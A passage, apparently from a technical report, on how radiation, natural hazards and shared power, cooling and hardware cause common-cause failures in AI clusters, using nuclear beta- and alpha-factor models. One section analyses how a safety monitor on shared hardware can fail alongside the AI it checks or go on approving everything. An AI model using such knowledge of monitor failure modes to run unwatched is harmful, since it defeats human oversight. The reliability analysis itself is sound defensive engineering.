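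| Earthquake | Ground, building, floor | Rack anchors, pipe joints, storage | Toppled racks, broken pipes | Obvious, or a motion sensor | The cluster and every checkpoint may be lost | Anchoring, flexible pipes, a checkpoint copy off site |

Filling in the detection column exposes a weakness in the design. The monitoring computer shares a substation with the GPUs, so a deep enough voltage sag switches them all off together. In the neutron row, the monitor stays on but has nothing to detect.

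For a real analysis, an engineer would split the earthquake row because it has three entry elements, each with its own fault and defence. Anchoring the racks does not protect a rigid pipe joint, and protecting both the racks and the joint does not restore a checkpoint from a crushed disk.

The coolant leak starts inside the building, so nuclear engineers would call it an internal hazard, one that the operator has a chance to prevent. Like the other hazards, it reaches the computer from outside and through the same steps, and an earthquake could cause it by breaking the joint.

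Nuclear operators use a similar document, the hazard schedule, which links hazards to protective measures for each building or room. ONR expects it to include how often each event occurs and whether each defence is passive, automatic or manual. Here, rack anchors are passive, batteries switch on automatically, and returning to an older checkpoint is manual. The weak point in the neutron row is that a person must know something went wrong before they can return to an older checkpoint.

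### Why no list can be shown to be complete

Decker and colleagues regard their list as comprehensive because it contains every type of hazard that international and European nuclear bodies had already cited. Checking against earlier lists is a sensible way to avoid leaving out known hazards, but it can't reveal a hazard that all of those lists missed. ONR warns that its own list is not exhaustive, since local conditions and a plant's design can add others.

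New technology can turn a harmless influence into a hazard. Before 1978, nobody listing hazards to memory chips would have included uranium in a ceramics factory's water supply. Safety equipment can also create hazards. At ING Bank, the noise of fire-extinguishing gas damaged hard disks. EPRI's taxonomy, last reviewed in March 2026, has no entry for loud sound.

Combinations are even harder, because 97 hazards form 4,656 possible pairs and 147,440 possible groups of three, before considering how strong each event is or which comes first. (Decker and colleagues give 5,151 pairs, which would require 102 hazards.) Experts can mark the most likely pairs, but nobody can study every sequence. ONR adds that the effects of a hazard last longer than the hazard itself. An earthquake lasts less than a minute, but heavy rain can come through the damaged roof weeks later.

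Engineers can partly solve this problem by preparing for effects as well as causes. In the Belgian study, a single frequency for loss of grid power covers ice, wind, lightning, wildfire and several other causes. Lightning would account for about 19% of it and solar storms for 4%. The plant needs much the same backup power whatever the cause, even one that nobody listed. Likewise, an AI developer with a checkpoint in another city can recover from the loss of a data hall without having foreseen the cause. To catch silent errors, developers need to check results even when nobody suspects a disturbance, and these checks catch only the kinds of error they cover.

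## How does location change the exposure of AI hardware?

About six times as many fast neutrons reach a chip in Los Alamos as in New York, and several hundred times as many reach one in a cruising aircraft. In low Earth orbit, where the particles are mainly protons instead of neutrons, the flux is about ten thousand times New York's. Exposure to earthquakes, floods and storms also varies widely between sites. Published estimates of the share of data centres they threaten range from 6% to 79%, mainly because definitions of risk differ.

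### Altitude and latitude

Air absorbs neutrons, so the flux depends mostly on how much air lies overhead. The JEDEC standard for soft-error tests scales it from New York's as

$$\frac{\Phi}{\Phi_{\text{New York}}} = B \times \exp\left(\frac{1033-d}{131.3}\right)$$

Here d is the mass of air above each square centimetre, in grams, and B corrects for the Earth's magnetic field. Removing 91 grams of air doubles the flux. Woolf, Sinclair and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement of secondary cosmic-ray neutrons near the geomagnetic North Pole*, give the standard's formula for the average air pressure p, in hectopascals (hPa), at a height of z metres:

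$$p = \left(\frac{44{,}331.5-z}{11{,}880.5}\right)^{5.256}$$

Multiplying p by 1.02 gives d.

| Place | Height | Pressure | d | Effect of height | B | Flux relative to New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Sea level | 1,013 hPa | 1,033 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Los Alamos | 2,300 m | 766 hPa | 781 | 6.8 | About 0.9 | About 6 |
| Cruising aircraft | 11,000 m | 226 hPa | 231 | 450 | About 1 | About 450 |

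The aircraft figure is probably too high. *Altitude variation of cosmic-ray neutrons* reports that the radiation dose from neutrons rises only linearly between 6,000 and 11,280 metres, so an exponential formula overestimates it at high enough altitudes. Engineers who design aircraft electronics usually assume 6,000 neutrons per square centimetre per hour at 12,200 metres, which is 460 times New York's flux. The formula would give about 600 times.

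Earth's magnetic field deflects more cosmic rays near the equator than near the poles. In the model Woolf and colleagues describe, the factor for this effect, B, rises from 0.60 just south of the equator to 1.02 at the poles, with an uncertainty of about 20%. Their neutron counts in Canada agreed with the model except on a dry mountain top in the far north, where they counted about 20% more slow neutrons than it predicted.

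Neutron flux differs much less between most data centres than between New York and Los Alamos. Asorey and Mayo-García (2022), in *Calculation of the High-Energy Neutron Flux for Anticipating Errors and Recovery Techniques*, simulated the flux of neutrons above 50 MeV at 23 supercomputer sites. The flux ranged from 3.7 per square centimetre per hour in Guangzhou to 26.4 in Los Alamos, but no other site exceeded 7.7.

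Low air pressure also lets more neutrons through. During Superstorm Sandy in 2012, the pressure at a neutron monitor in Delaware fell by 64 hPa in four days and its neutron count rose by 60%, close to the 64% the formula predicts. Asorey and Mayo-García suggest that operators use a barometer to anticipate errors before assigning critical jobs. This would hardly help in ordinary weather, since a drop of 8 hPa at their site in Kobe would raise the flux by only about 5%.

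### A comparison of two supercomputers

Sridharan, Stearley and colleagues (2013), in *Feng Shui of Supercomputer Memory*, came close to the comparison between altitudes that would separate faults caused by neutrons from those caused by defects. They studied two supercomputers, Cielo at Los Alamos and Jaguar at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which both used AMD processors with 45-nanometre features and similar SRAM cells. Cielo had 2.3 to 3.5 times as many SRAM faults per bit, depending on the part of the processor. For the largest cache, Computerworld's *SC13* reports 735 transient faults on Cielo for every 219 on Jaguar.

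Sridharan and colleagues report that the neutron flux at Los Alamos is 4.39 times that at Oak Ridge. If the machines differed only in neutron flux, neutrons caused about 38 to 74% of the SRAM faults on Jaguar and 73 to 93% of those on Cielo. Asorey and Mayo-García's simulation implies a flux ratio of 5.5, which would lower Jaguar's share to between 29 and 56%. On either estimate, neutrons caused a far larger share of these cache faults than of the memory interruptions in Meta's training runs. The two results are compatible because SRAM became much less resistant to neutrons than DRAM, and over 98% of the cache faults were transient.

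### Position inside the hall

On both machines, SRAM in the top third of a rack had about 20% more faults than SRAM in the bottom third. The height difference can't explain this, since two metres of air change the neutron flux by only about 0.2%. Sridharan and colleagues suggest temperature as one cause, because cold air entered Cielo's racks from the floor and warmed as it rose. They also suggest that the upper equipment may have shielded the equipment below from neutrons.

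Shielding is a plausible explanation for the 20% difference. If metal and circuit boards absorb neutrons about as well as the same mass of air, it would take roughly 240 kilograms of equipment above each square metre, which a full supercomputer rack could easily contain. But the study can't separate the two causes, and both may have contributed.

DRAM faults on Cielo showed a different pattern, with more faults in the lower-numbered racks. Those racks held more memory from one manufacturer, whose chips had 3.9 times as many faults as those of the best of the three suppliers. Once Sridharan and colleagues accounted for the manufacturer, they found no clear effect of position on DRAM faults. Without that correction, the pattern could have been mistaken for the effect of a hot spot or a bad power circuit. Other studies of temperature and memory errors could make a similar mistake if they ignore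 who made the chips.

### Water, concrete and slow neutrons

Hydrogen slows neutrons efficiently, so water near a computer turns some fast neutrons into slow ones. Concrete does the same because it contains water. Slow neutrons affect only chips that contain boron-10, but in tests that Asorey and Mayo-García cite, they accounted for up to 59% of the error rate for some programs on some devices.

Daniel Oliveira and colleagues placed about five centimetres of water over a detector at Los Alamos and counted roughly a quarter more slow neutrons. If a cooling system had the same effect on the most sensitive of those devices, its total error rate would rise by about 15%. That increase is smaller than the difference between many pairs of cities, so it is a poor reason to avoid liquid cooling.

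Water in the ground can reduce the number of neutrons, because it captures some that would otherwise scatter back up. Woolf and colleagues cite a calculation that the neutron flux over perfectly dry earth is about twice that over earth with 4% water, which may explain their high counts on the dry mountain. Asorey and Mayo-García expect rain to increase slow neutrons, perhaps doubling them, but they had not yet simulated this. The general model can be wrong by a factor of two for slow neutrons, so an operator who cares about them has to measure them inside the building.

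### How many data centres are in hazard-prone areas?

In 2026, several groups published estimates of how exposed data centers are to natural hazards. First Street's *Climate risk in global data center markets* (2026) covers 97 regional markets. *Most AI Data Centers Planned in Areas with High Natural Disaster Risk* (O'Rourke, 2026) reports on the insurer MS Amlin's study of planned projects in the United States. TechRadar compares MS Amlin's results with those of researchers at Texas A&M University. Swiss Re's *Data centers* deals with storms, and CarbonCopy's *154 upcoming data centre hubs are in climate-risk hotspots* describes an analysis by the climate-risk firm XDI.

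| Estimate by | What it covers | Share at risk | Meaning of "at risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Street | Worldwide capacity | 79% | In a market with elevated flood, wind or wildfire risk |
| First Street | Worldwide capacity | 54% | In a market with 50 or more days a year above 32°C, or droughts of 15 or more weeks |
| MS Amlin | 670 US projects, planned or under construction | 56% | In a state highly exposed to hurricanes, severe thunderstorms, earthquakes or winter storms |
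| Texas A&M | 2,660 US data centres | 34%, 30% and 29% | In a hot spot for hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes, respectively |
| Swiss Re | US capacity | About 40% | In a zone with significant tornado activity |
| XDI | 2,595 planned data centres worldwide | 6% | At high risk of climate damage if built to a low standard of resilience |

The larger shares describe regions rather than individual buildings. First Street counts a market as exposed to severe flood or wind risk if floods would cover at least 7.5% of its area or if the average maximum wind speed reaches 55 miles an hour, so a data centre on high ground counts the same as one beside a river in the same market. Wind at that speed rarely damages a concrete building, though it can bring down the power lines that supply it. MS Amlin's method is coarser because it gives each state a single rating.

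XDI's 6% is the narrowest estimate because it concerns damage to the data centres themselves. It probably understates the risk of an outage. Carrier Management (2026) quotes XDI's warning that a data centre built to withstand extreme weather may still fail if the infrastructure around it does.

The two studies differ most on earthquakes. According to TechRadar, only 3% of the projects in MS Amlin's study are in earthquake-prone areas, compared with 29% of the data centres in the Texas A&M study. MS Amlin rated the states where companies plan to build, while the Texas A&M study was a search for hot spots among a much larger set of data centres. Severe thunderstorms dominate MS Amlin's total, according to Actuarial Post's *51% of planned US data centres at risk of destructive storms*.

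First Street leaves out earthquakes and ranks the San Francisco Bay Area, which lies on several major faults, as the sixth-safest market. Allianz Commercial's *Questions and answers* (2026) also gives a figure of 79%, but describes it as exposure to natural catastrophes in general. If the number comes from First Street, that description is too broad.

These shares are not outage probabilities. To estimate those, an operator would need hazard and fragility curves for the particular site, like those for the hypothetical data centre described earlier. The ranking of locations also depends on the hazard. First Street rates Johor in Malaysia as the riskiest market, but it is close to the equator and receives at least a third fewer neutrons than New York.

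### Aircraft and the A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 descended for several seconds without a command from its pilots. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* identifies the flight as a JetBlue service from Cancún to Newark. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent, but the crew diverted to Tampa with 15 reported injuries, according to Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025).

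Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that its analysis of the event had found that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data" the flight controls need. According to a working paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, the mechanism was a single-event upset in the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the plane's pitch and roll. Investigators concluded that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overstress the airframe.

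Airbus asked airlines to update about 6,000 aircraft, and the European regulator, EASA, grounded any that had not received the fix by 30 November, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. Nation Thailand's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare* identifies the vulnerable software as version L104.

The computer's vulnerability is better established than the cause of this descent, because a particle strike leaves no trace. Neutron monitors on the ground recorded no solar particle storm that day, so an ordinary cosmic ray from outside the solar system is at least as likely a source as the Sun. The remedy is much the same either way, because the computer has to tolerate upsets from both.

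An AI chip in an A320 would receive the same neutrons as the aircraft's flight computer, which is not an AI system. At 460 times New York's neutron flux, a chip like Google's would have a silent error about every two to three years of flight. If 6,000 aircraft each carried one such chip and flew ten hours a day, the fleet would have two or three silent errors a day.

### Radiation tests for AI chips in orbit

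Google's Project Suncatcher proposes AI data centres made of solar-powered satellites. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that chips in a low orbit with almost constant sunlight, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium, would receive a radiation dose of 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. One hundred rad is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram. Radiation gradually builds up charge in a chip's insulating layers, so the total dose matters as well as individual particle strikes.

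The Google team irradiated the TPU from below in the proton-beam test described earlier because the main heat sink would have blocked the beam from above. The table's last column converts the results to the expected dose in orbit.

| Event | Dose in the test | Equivalent in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error | One per 14 to 20 rad | 8 to 10 a year per chip |
| Uncorrectable error in high-bandwidth memory | One per 44 rad | 3 or 4 a year per chip |
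| Crash traced to the host's processor | One per 450 rad | One every 3 years |
| Crash traced to the host's memory | One per 400 rad | One every 2.7 years |
| First irregularities in high-bandwidth memory | After 2,000 rad | After 13 years |
| Highest dose tested, with no permanent failure | 15,000 rad | 100 years |

The chip therefore has a comfortable margin against gradual damage, though only one unit received the highest dose. A proton beam also doesn't reproduce the heaviest cosmic rays, which free much more charge and can cause destructive short circuits.

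Silent errors are a bigger problem. A healthy chip in orbit would have one about every six weeks, as often as the median defective accelerator did in Google's checks on the ground. A fleet of 100,000 chips would have one every 36 seconds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think this rate is probably acceptable for inference, since a chip that gives one answer a second would make about one error in three million answers. They leave its effect on training to further study. The 32-chip cluster described earlier would have a silent error about every 30 hours of training.

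*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules out radiation-hardened chips because they cost more, run more slowly and are several generations behind. It proposes error-correcting codes, or procedures to detect errors and recover from them. Error-correcting codes alone would miss the silent errors in Google's test. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends several layers of protection, including repeated calculations and plausibility checks on outputs. The software would also adjust its checkpoints and repetition to the radiation, which varies along the orbit. For example, satellites in low orbit pass through far more protons over the South Atlantic, where the Earth's radiation belt dips closest to the ground.

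Flight experience is limited. *Space-CIM* (2026) reports the first use of an NVIDIA H100 in orbit, which included training nanoGPT, a small language model. This shows that a commercial GPU can work in orbit. It is weak evidence about error rates, because if an H100 is about as sensitive as Google's chip, most training runs of a few days would finish without a silent error.

### What a move removes and adds

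The next table compares one chip like Google's at different locations. It covers only silent errors from radiation, because a chip's manufacturing defects don't depend on its location.

| Location | Time between silent errors | Hazards it reduces | Hazards it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 1,000 to 1,500 years | – | – |
| Vault under 20 metres of rock | Far longer | Wind, wildfire | Groundwater, difficult cooling |
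| Los Alamos | 160 to 240 years | Coastal flooding | Wildfire, thin air for cooling |
| Aircraft at 12,200 metres | 2 to 3 years | Earthquakes, floods | Turbulence, lightning |
| Low Earth orbit | 5 to 7 weeks | Weather, earthquakes, grid failures | Space debris, cooling without air, no technicians |

Cooling is difficult in orbit because a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A surface at 60°C radiates about 630 watts per square metre. One of Microsoft's 136-kilowatt racks would need a panel of about 110 square metres that radiates from both sides, or a larger one if sunlight or heat from the Earth reached it. If the loop that carries heat to the panel leaked or its pump failed, the machines would stop, as they would on the ground, but nobody could repair the loop in orbit.

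Agüera y Arcas and colleagues regard spare chips as the simplest way to deal with the lack of repairs. The number needed depends heavily on hardware quality. In Meta's 32,000-GPU run, faulty GPUs caused 0.9 interruptions per million GPU-hours. If each interruption meant a lost chip, about 4% of the chips would fail in five years. At the Llama 3 run's rate of 7 per million GPU-hours, about a quarter would fail.

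## Why can one event defeat several backups at once?

Backups fail together when they share something that one event can affect, such as a room, a power feed, a coolant loop or a design flaw. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If two machines each fail one time in a thousand, independently of each other, they fail together one time in a million. If 5% of their failures have a shared cause, they fail together about 50 times as often.

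### Causes, coupling factors and missing defences

Nuclear engineers have modelled common-cause failures since the 1980s, because reactors depend on duplicate pumps and generators. For each failure, they look for the cause, the coupling factors that exposed other components to it, and the defences that were missing. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) repeats an example from US guidance in which humid air from a steam leak disabled a pump whose control cabinet a maintenance crew had failed to seal.

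Suppose a second pump stands in the same room, and the same crew left its cabinet unsealed too. The steam then disables both pumps. The shared room and crew are coupling factors, and the seal is the missing defence. Sealing one cabinet, or putting one pump in another room, would have saved that pump even if the steam still leaked.

Coupling factors fall into three classes: shared hardware (a design, a part or an installation team), shared operation (staff, procedures or a maintenance schedule) and shared environment. Engineers divide the environmental class into external and internal. Components share an external environment if they are in the same place, and an internal one if the same fluid runs through them. A shared coolant loop is therefore an environmental coupling factor even between machines in different rooms.

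*Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021) sorts 434 common-cause failures from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) database.

| Coupling factor | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 210 | 48% |
| Operation | 144 | 33% |
| External environment (same location) | 49 | 11% |
| Internal environment (same fluid) | 31 | 7% |

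Of the 49 events that the database attributes to extreme environmental stress, 32 spread through a shared location, 9 through a shared fluid and 8 through shared hardware or maintenance. Assigning just one of these coupling factors to each event takes judgement.

Shared environments cause a minority of these events, but environmental failures can be unusually likely to affect several components. Among components that failed while running, 8 of 59 environmental failures (14%) were common-cause failures, compared with 20 of 1,598 failures from all other causes (1.3%). (The 14% figure appears in the study as 0.0136 because of a misplaced decimal point.) Among components that failed to start, the share was about 2% in both groups.

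Extreme conditions, such as debris clogging a cooling-water intake, are the clearest example of one event disabling several backups. Wishart and colleagues report that about 22% of failures from such conditions would affect both components of a pair, compared with about 2% of failures in general.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest model of common-cause failure has one extra number, beta (β), which is the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. If Q is the probability that the component fails, then βQ is the shared part and (1 − β)Q is the independent part. Two replicas both fail if each fails independently or if one shared event disables both:

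$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx [(1-\beta)Q]^2 + \beta Q$$

With Q = 0.001 and β = 0.05, this is

$$(0.00095)^2 + 0.00005 \approx 5.1\times10^{-5}$$

Two independent replicas would both fail with a probability of 10⁻⁶. Nearly all of the difference comes from the second term, which doesn't shrink when an operator adds more replicas. A third replica would only lower the probability that all replicas fail from 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing β to 0.005 would lower it to 6 × 10⁻⁶ with two replicas.

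Engineers who have no failure data can estimate β by scoring a system's defences. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme that scores eight features, including separation, diversity, testing and safety culture. For hardware, the scores add up to a β between 0.001 and 0.3. A system with middling scores throughout has a β of about 0.017, which rises to 0.062 if it has the worst score for separation. Reliability engineers chose the weights by judgement, so these values are more a guide to priorities than a measurement.

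For software, Shorthill and colleagues let β rise as high as 0.999 and consider how similar the inputs are instead of how physically separate the components are. Identical programs, including identical copies of an AI model, will usually make the same mistake when they receive the same input, no matter how far apart their computers are.

### The alpha-factor model

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared event disables every component in the group. In a group of four, an event may disable only two or three. The alpha-factor model allows for this with a separate number, α_k, for each possible size of failure:

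$$\alpha_k = \frac{\text{failure events that disable exactly } k \text{ components}}{\text{all failure events}}$$

NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* gives values for failures while running in groups of four emergency diesel generators. Out of 10,000 such failure events, about 9,870 would disable one generator, 71 would disable two, 46 would disable three and 15 would disable all four.

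If engineers test the components in turn, the probability that one particular set of k components fails together is

$$Q_k = \frac{\alpha_k\,Q}{\binom{m-1}{k-1}}$$

where m is the size of the group. The denominator counts the possible sets of partners. In a group of four, a generator has three possible partners in a double failure but only one possible set of partners in a quadruple failure. If each generator fails 3% of the time, all four fail together with a probability of about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Four independent generators would do so with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁷.

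### Replicas that share only some coupling factors

Both models assume that all components in a group share the same coupling factors. In the example cluster from the first section, replicas 1 and 2 share a rack, and replica 3 is in another. All three run the same software on the same type of GPU and use the same power feed and coolant.

Shorthill and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which components A, B and C follow the same procedures but only A and B share a location. They use Kančev and Čepin's method, which puts a component in several groups and gives each group its own β. For the cluster, suppose that 3% of each replica's failures come from causes that all three replicas share, and that another 2% of replica 1's and replica 2's failures come from their shared rack. Each replica again fails with a probability of 0.001.

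| Outcome | Replicas 1 and 2 share a rack | All three in separate racks |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas 1 and 2 fail | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Replicas 1 and 3 fail | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| At least two fail | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All three fail | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Separate racks would therefore help a system that needs two working replicas, such as one whose replicas vote on a result. They would do almost nothing to prevent the loss of all three, because the causes that reach all three replicas do not depend on the rack. Using a β of 0.05 for the whole group, without making these distinctions, would overestimate the chance of losing all three by two-thirds.

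O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, show how to calculate partial coupling from failure records. Their example uses invented data for three pumps, each with a 0.002 probability of failure. Pumps 1 and 2 share a room and a maintenance crew, while pumps 1 and 3 share only an installation procedure.

| Cause of failure | Share of pump failures | Chance that it spreads to a pump with the same coupling factor |
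|---|---|---|
| Location | 50% | 5.7% |
| Maintenance | 35% | 3% |
| Installation | 15% | 0.7% |

A shared cause therefore disables pumps 1 and 2 with a probability of

$$0.002\times(0.5\times0.057+0.35\times0.03)\approx7.8\times10^{-5}$$

The probability for pumps 1 and 3 is 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, about 37 times lower. But the pumps also depend on two generators that share a room, a crew and an installation procedure. The joint failure of the generators accounts for about 93% of the system's failure probability, including 72% from shared causes, so a fourth pump would help little.

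### Failure domains in the example cluster

A failure domain is the set of machines that one event can take down together. Each machine belongs to several domains, because its rack, power feed and coolant loop can fail separately.

| Event | Machines that stop | Machines that keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant leak in rack 1 | Replicas 1 and 2 | Replicas 3 and 4, storage, monitoring computer |
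| Feed A fails | Replicas 1, 2 and 3 | Replica 4, storage, monitoring computer |
| Feed B fails | Replica 4, storage, monitoring computer | Replicas 1, 2 and 3 |
| Coolant pump stops | All replicas, storage | Monitoring computer |
| Substation fails | All | None |

The failure of feed B stops the fewest GPUs of any of these events, but if the training software continues with the remaining three replicas, the job can neither save a checkpoint nor respond to a halt command from the monitoring computer. Moving the monitoring computer to feed A would not solve the problem, because replica 4 could then run unmonitored if feed A failed. Giving the monitoring computer two power cords, one on each feed, would protect it from the loss of either feed.

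A second coolant pump would help only if it had its own power and controls. Even then, both pumps would push the same liquid, so corrosion products or a bad batch of coolant could clog the whole loop.

An operator needs both old and distant copies of a model's checkpoints, because they protect against different threats. A copy in another city survives a fire in the data hall, but it includes any silent error that was in the weights when they were copied. Older checkpoints saved before the error don't contain it, but they burn with the rest if they are stored in the same hall.

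Engineers can put a shared part they already know about, such as the substation, in the fault tree, as in the earlier example, and should reserve β for shared causes they have not identified. Including the substation in both would count its failures twice.

Wishart and colleagues make the same argument about extreme environmental events, which they want engineers to model as consequences of a particular hazard. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply it to digital controls in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. Duplicate controllers failing together is a common-cause failure in the usual sense, but if one controller fails and disables many pumps and valves, engineers should model that dependency explicitly.

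### How independent are cloud zones?

Two reactors at one nuclear site are roughly comparable to two availability zones in a cloud region. The NRC searched 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021 and found only ten that affected similar equipment at both reactors. The search matched events by date and could have missed some, but it suggests that failures are less strongly linked between reactors than within one.

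Six of the ten involved strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water from rivers, lakes or the sea. Ice or marine life can block the strainers of both reactors at once, and the NRC thinks such events could link failures as strongly between reactors as within one. For most other equipment, it tells analysts to divide the usual common-cause values by ten until better estimates are available.

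Suppose each of two cloud zones is down 0.1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down at once for about 32 seconds a year. With a β of 0.05, this rises to 27 minutes, and reducing β to 0.005 brings it down to about three minutes. The real β for cloud zones could lie outside this range.

An attacker can deliberately strike every zone. The strikes in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 disabled two of Amazon's three zones there, which no β estimated from accidents could have predicted. Customers who kept copies in another region still had their data, but they also needed a quick way to switch to those copies. OpenAI had no quick way to switch to its own copies during its outage of December 2024.

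### A monitor that shares hardware with the AI it watches

Some AI systems include a monitor, often a second model, that checks the first model's outputs and can block them or halt the system. Running both on the same server saves money and avoids network delays. If the server loses power, both stop, which is usually harmless because there is no output left to check. The danger arises when the AI keeps running without its monitor or when a fault corrupts both.

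Suppose a hardware fault spoils one job in a thousand, and the monitor misses 1% of spoiled jobs. If the monitor's misses are independent of the fault, one job in 100,000 is spoiled and gets past it. Now suppose that 5% of the faults also disable the monitor. The probability becomes

$$0.001\times(0.05+0.95\times0.01)\approx6\times10^{-5}$$

This is six times as high. Making the monitor ten times better at spotting bad outputs would lower it only to 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. On independent hardware, the same improvement would lower it to 10⁻⁶. The 5% is an assumption. The studies of AI clusters described earlier do not report how often such double failures occur.

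How far apart the monitor and the AI need to be depends on the fault. The next table covers a monitor that repeats the AI's calculation and compares the results.

| Fault in the original calculation | Repeat on the same chip | Repeat on another chip of the same type | Repeat on a different type of chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle strike on a circuit | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Defect in one chip | May repeat the error | Detects it | Detects it |
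| Design flaw in the chip type | Probably repeats the error | Probably repeats the error | Detects it |
| False reading from a shared sensor | Repeats the error | Repeats the error | Repeats the error |

A monitor that runs a different model is less likely to make the same mistake, but a defective circuit can still corrupt its output. Using a different chip doesn't protect the monitor from the faulty sensor, so it needs a sensor of its own.

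A designer can make the loss of the monitor less dangerous with a heartbeat, a signal that the monitor sends every few seconds. If the signal stops, the AI system halts automatically. In the example cluster, if feed B failed, a heartbeat would make training pause instead of continuing unmonitored. The drawback is that a monitor crash also halts a job that is running normally. In a moving car, an abrupt stop can itself be dangerous, so the car would have to respond more gently, such as by slowing down and pulling over.

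A heartbeat signal shows only that the monitor is running. A monitor on a defective chip could keep sending the heartbeat while approving everything. Operators can detect this by occasionally giving the monitor test cases it should reject.

### Separation, diversity and delay

Separation puts distance or barriers between backups, and diversity means building them differently. Separation mainly removes shared location, which was the coupling factor in only 11% of the US nuclear events. That figure understates the value of separation, because nuclear plants already separate much of their backup equipment, and the database contains the failures that occurred despite that separation. But a data centre operator who moves a backup to another city and uses the same hardware, firmware and maintenance schedule leaves most of the other coupling factors in place.

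Using different kinds of equipment as backups reduces the chance that a shared hardware weakness will make them fail together, but machines that look different often share parts. In 1998, two backup pumps at a US nuclear plant, one driven by an electric motor and the other by a steam turbine, both failed because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also warns that equipment from different manufacturers may have the same design. Similarly, AI accelerators from two companies may use memory chips from the same supplier.

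Diversity also makes errors harder to detect. Healthy chips of different types may round their results differently, so the operator has to accept small differences and can miss small errors as a result. Two types of hardware also need two sets of software and procedures, which gives staff more chances to make mistakes.

Separation adds delay. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through optical fibre, so a signal needs 1 millisecond for a round trip to a site 100 kilometres away and 10 milliseconds for one 1,000 kilometres away. How much this matters depends on how often the machines have to communicate:

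- Checkpoint copies travel once an hour, so the delay is irrelevant.
- A monitor that checks finished answers from 1,000 kilometres away delays each answer by 10 milliseconds, which a person using a chatbot would not notice.
- Replicas that exchange gradients once per training step lose about 1% of their speed to a 10-millisecond delay if a step takes one second.
- GPUs that share the work of a single replica may exchange results dozens of times per step. With 60 exchanges, the same delay would add 0.6 seconds to a one-second step.

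Operators can therefore spread replicas across sites much more easily than they can split one replica across sites. The amount of data that replicas must exchange is often a bigger obstacle than the distance. The gradients of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, and sending them over a terabit-per-second link takes more than a second. Operators can exchange gradients less often, but the replicas' weights then diverge between exchanges.

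Separation also makes the link an element of the catalogue entry. If somebody cuts the cable between an AI system and its distant monitor, the system must either stop or run unmonitored. A second cable helps only if it follows a different route.

### Do the nuclear figures apply to AI clusters?

A β from a nuclear plant may be badly wrong for an AI cluster. O'Connor and Mosleh say that one of the main limitations of these models is the assumption that such ratios can be transferred. The ratios differ widely even within nuclear plants. Ma and colleagues (2026) find that starting estimates of the alpha factors for strainers are two to three times the general average, while those for pumps and generators are 40 to 70% below it. A GPU, which runs almost continuously, may differ from a standby diesel generator more than a strainer differs from a pump.

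The ratios are uncertain even for the equipment they describe. Ma and colleagues (2021) found only four common-cause failures among 184 cases in which a diesel generator failed to start. That is 2.2%, but the long-run share could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 5.5%. Dividing the data by cause increases the uncertainty. In about a quarter of the cause-specific estimates that Wishart and colleagues reviewed, the upper end of the plausible range was more than 20 times the middle value.

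β can also change when the shared hazards stay the same. In the two-replica example, the independent failure probability is 0.00095 and the shared one is 0.00005. If better GPUs halved the independent part, β would rise from 0.05 to about 0.095, although floods and power cuts would be as common as before. This matters for AI clusters because their hardware can improve quickly, as GPU reliability did between Meta's two training runs. An operator would do better to estimate how often shared events occur at its own site than to use a β taken from elsewhere.

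These objections apply to the models' numbers, not their structure. Whatever the true β is, adding replicas cannot make total loss less likely than an event that disables all of them. Engineers can also use the models to identify which shared parts are worth separating, even when β is only a guess.

AI operators could eventually have better data on common-cause failures than the nuclear industry. Ma and colleagues (2026) report that US nuclear plants had 164 such failures in 1997–2001 but only 13 in 2017–2020. The decline is good for safety but makes estimates harder. ByteDance logged about 45,800 failures in its training jobs in three months. To estimate β from such logs, an operator would have to record which machines failed together and which rack, power feed, coolant loop, hardware model and firmware version they shared.

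The operator would also need to compare failures that happen at different times. The NRC counts two blocked strainers at neighbouring reactors as one event, although they failed four weeks apart. Contaminated coolant could likewise disable one rack in March and the next in April, and an analyst who compared only failures from the same hour would treat the two failures as independent.

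## Do AI risk catalogues and safety standards cover the physical environment?

Few AI risk catalogues mention physical disturbances to an AI system's hardware, and those that do seldom describe how they affect the model's behaviour. Safety standards for cars and industrial machinery cover hardware faults in more detail, but they do not apply to a chatbot in a data centre.

### Six catalogues compared

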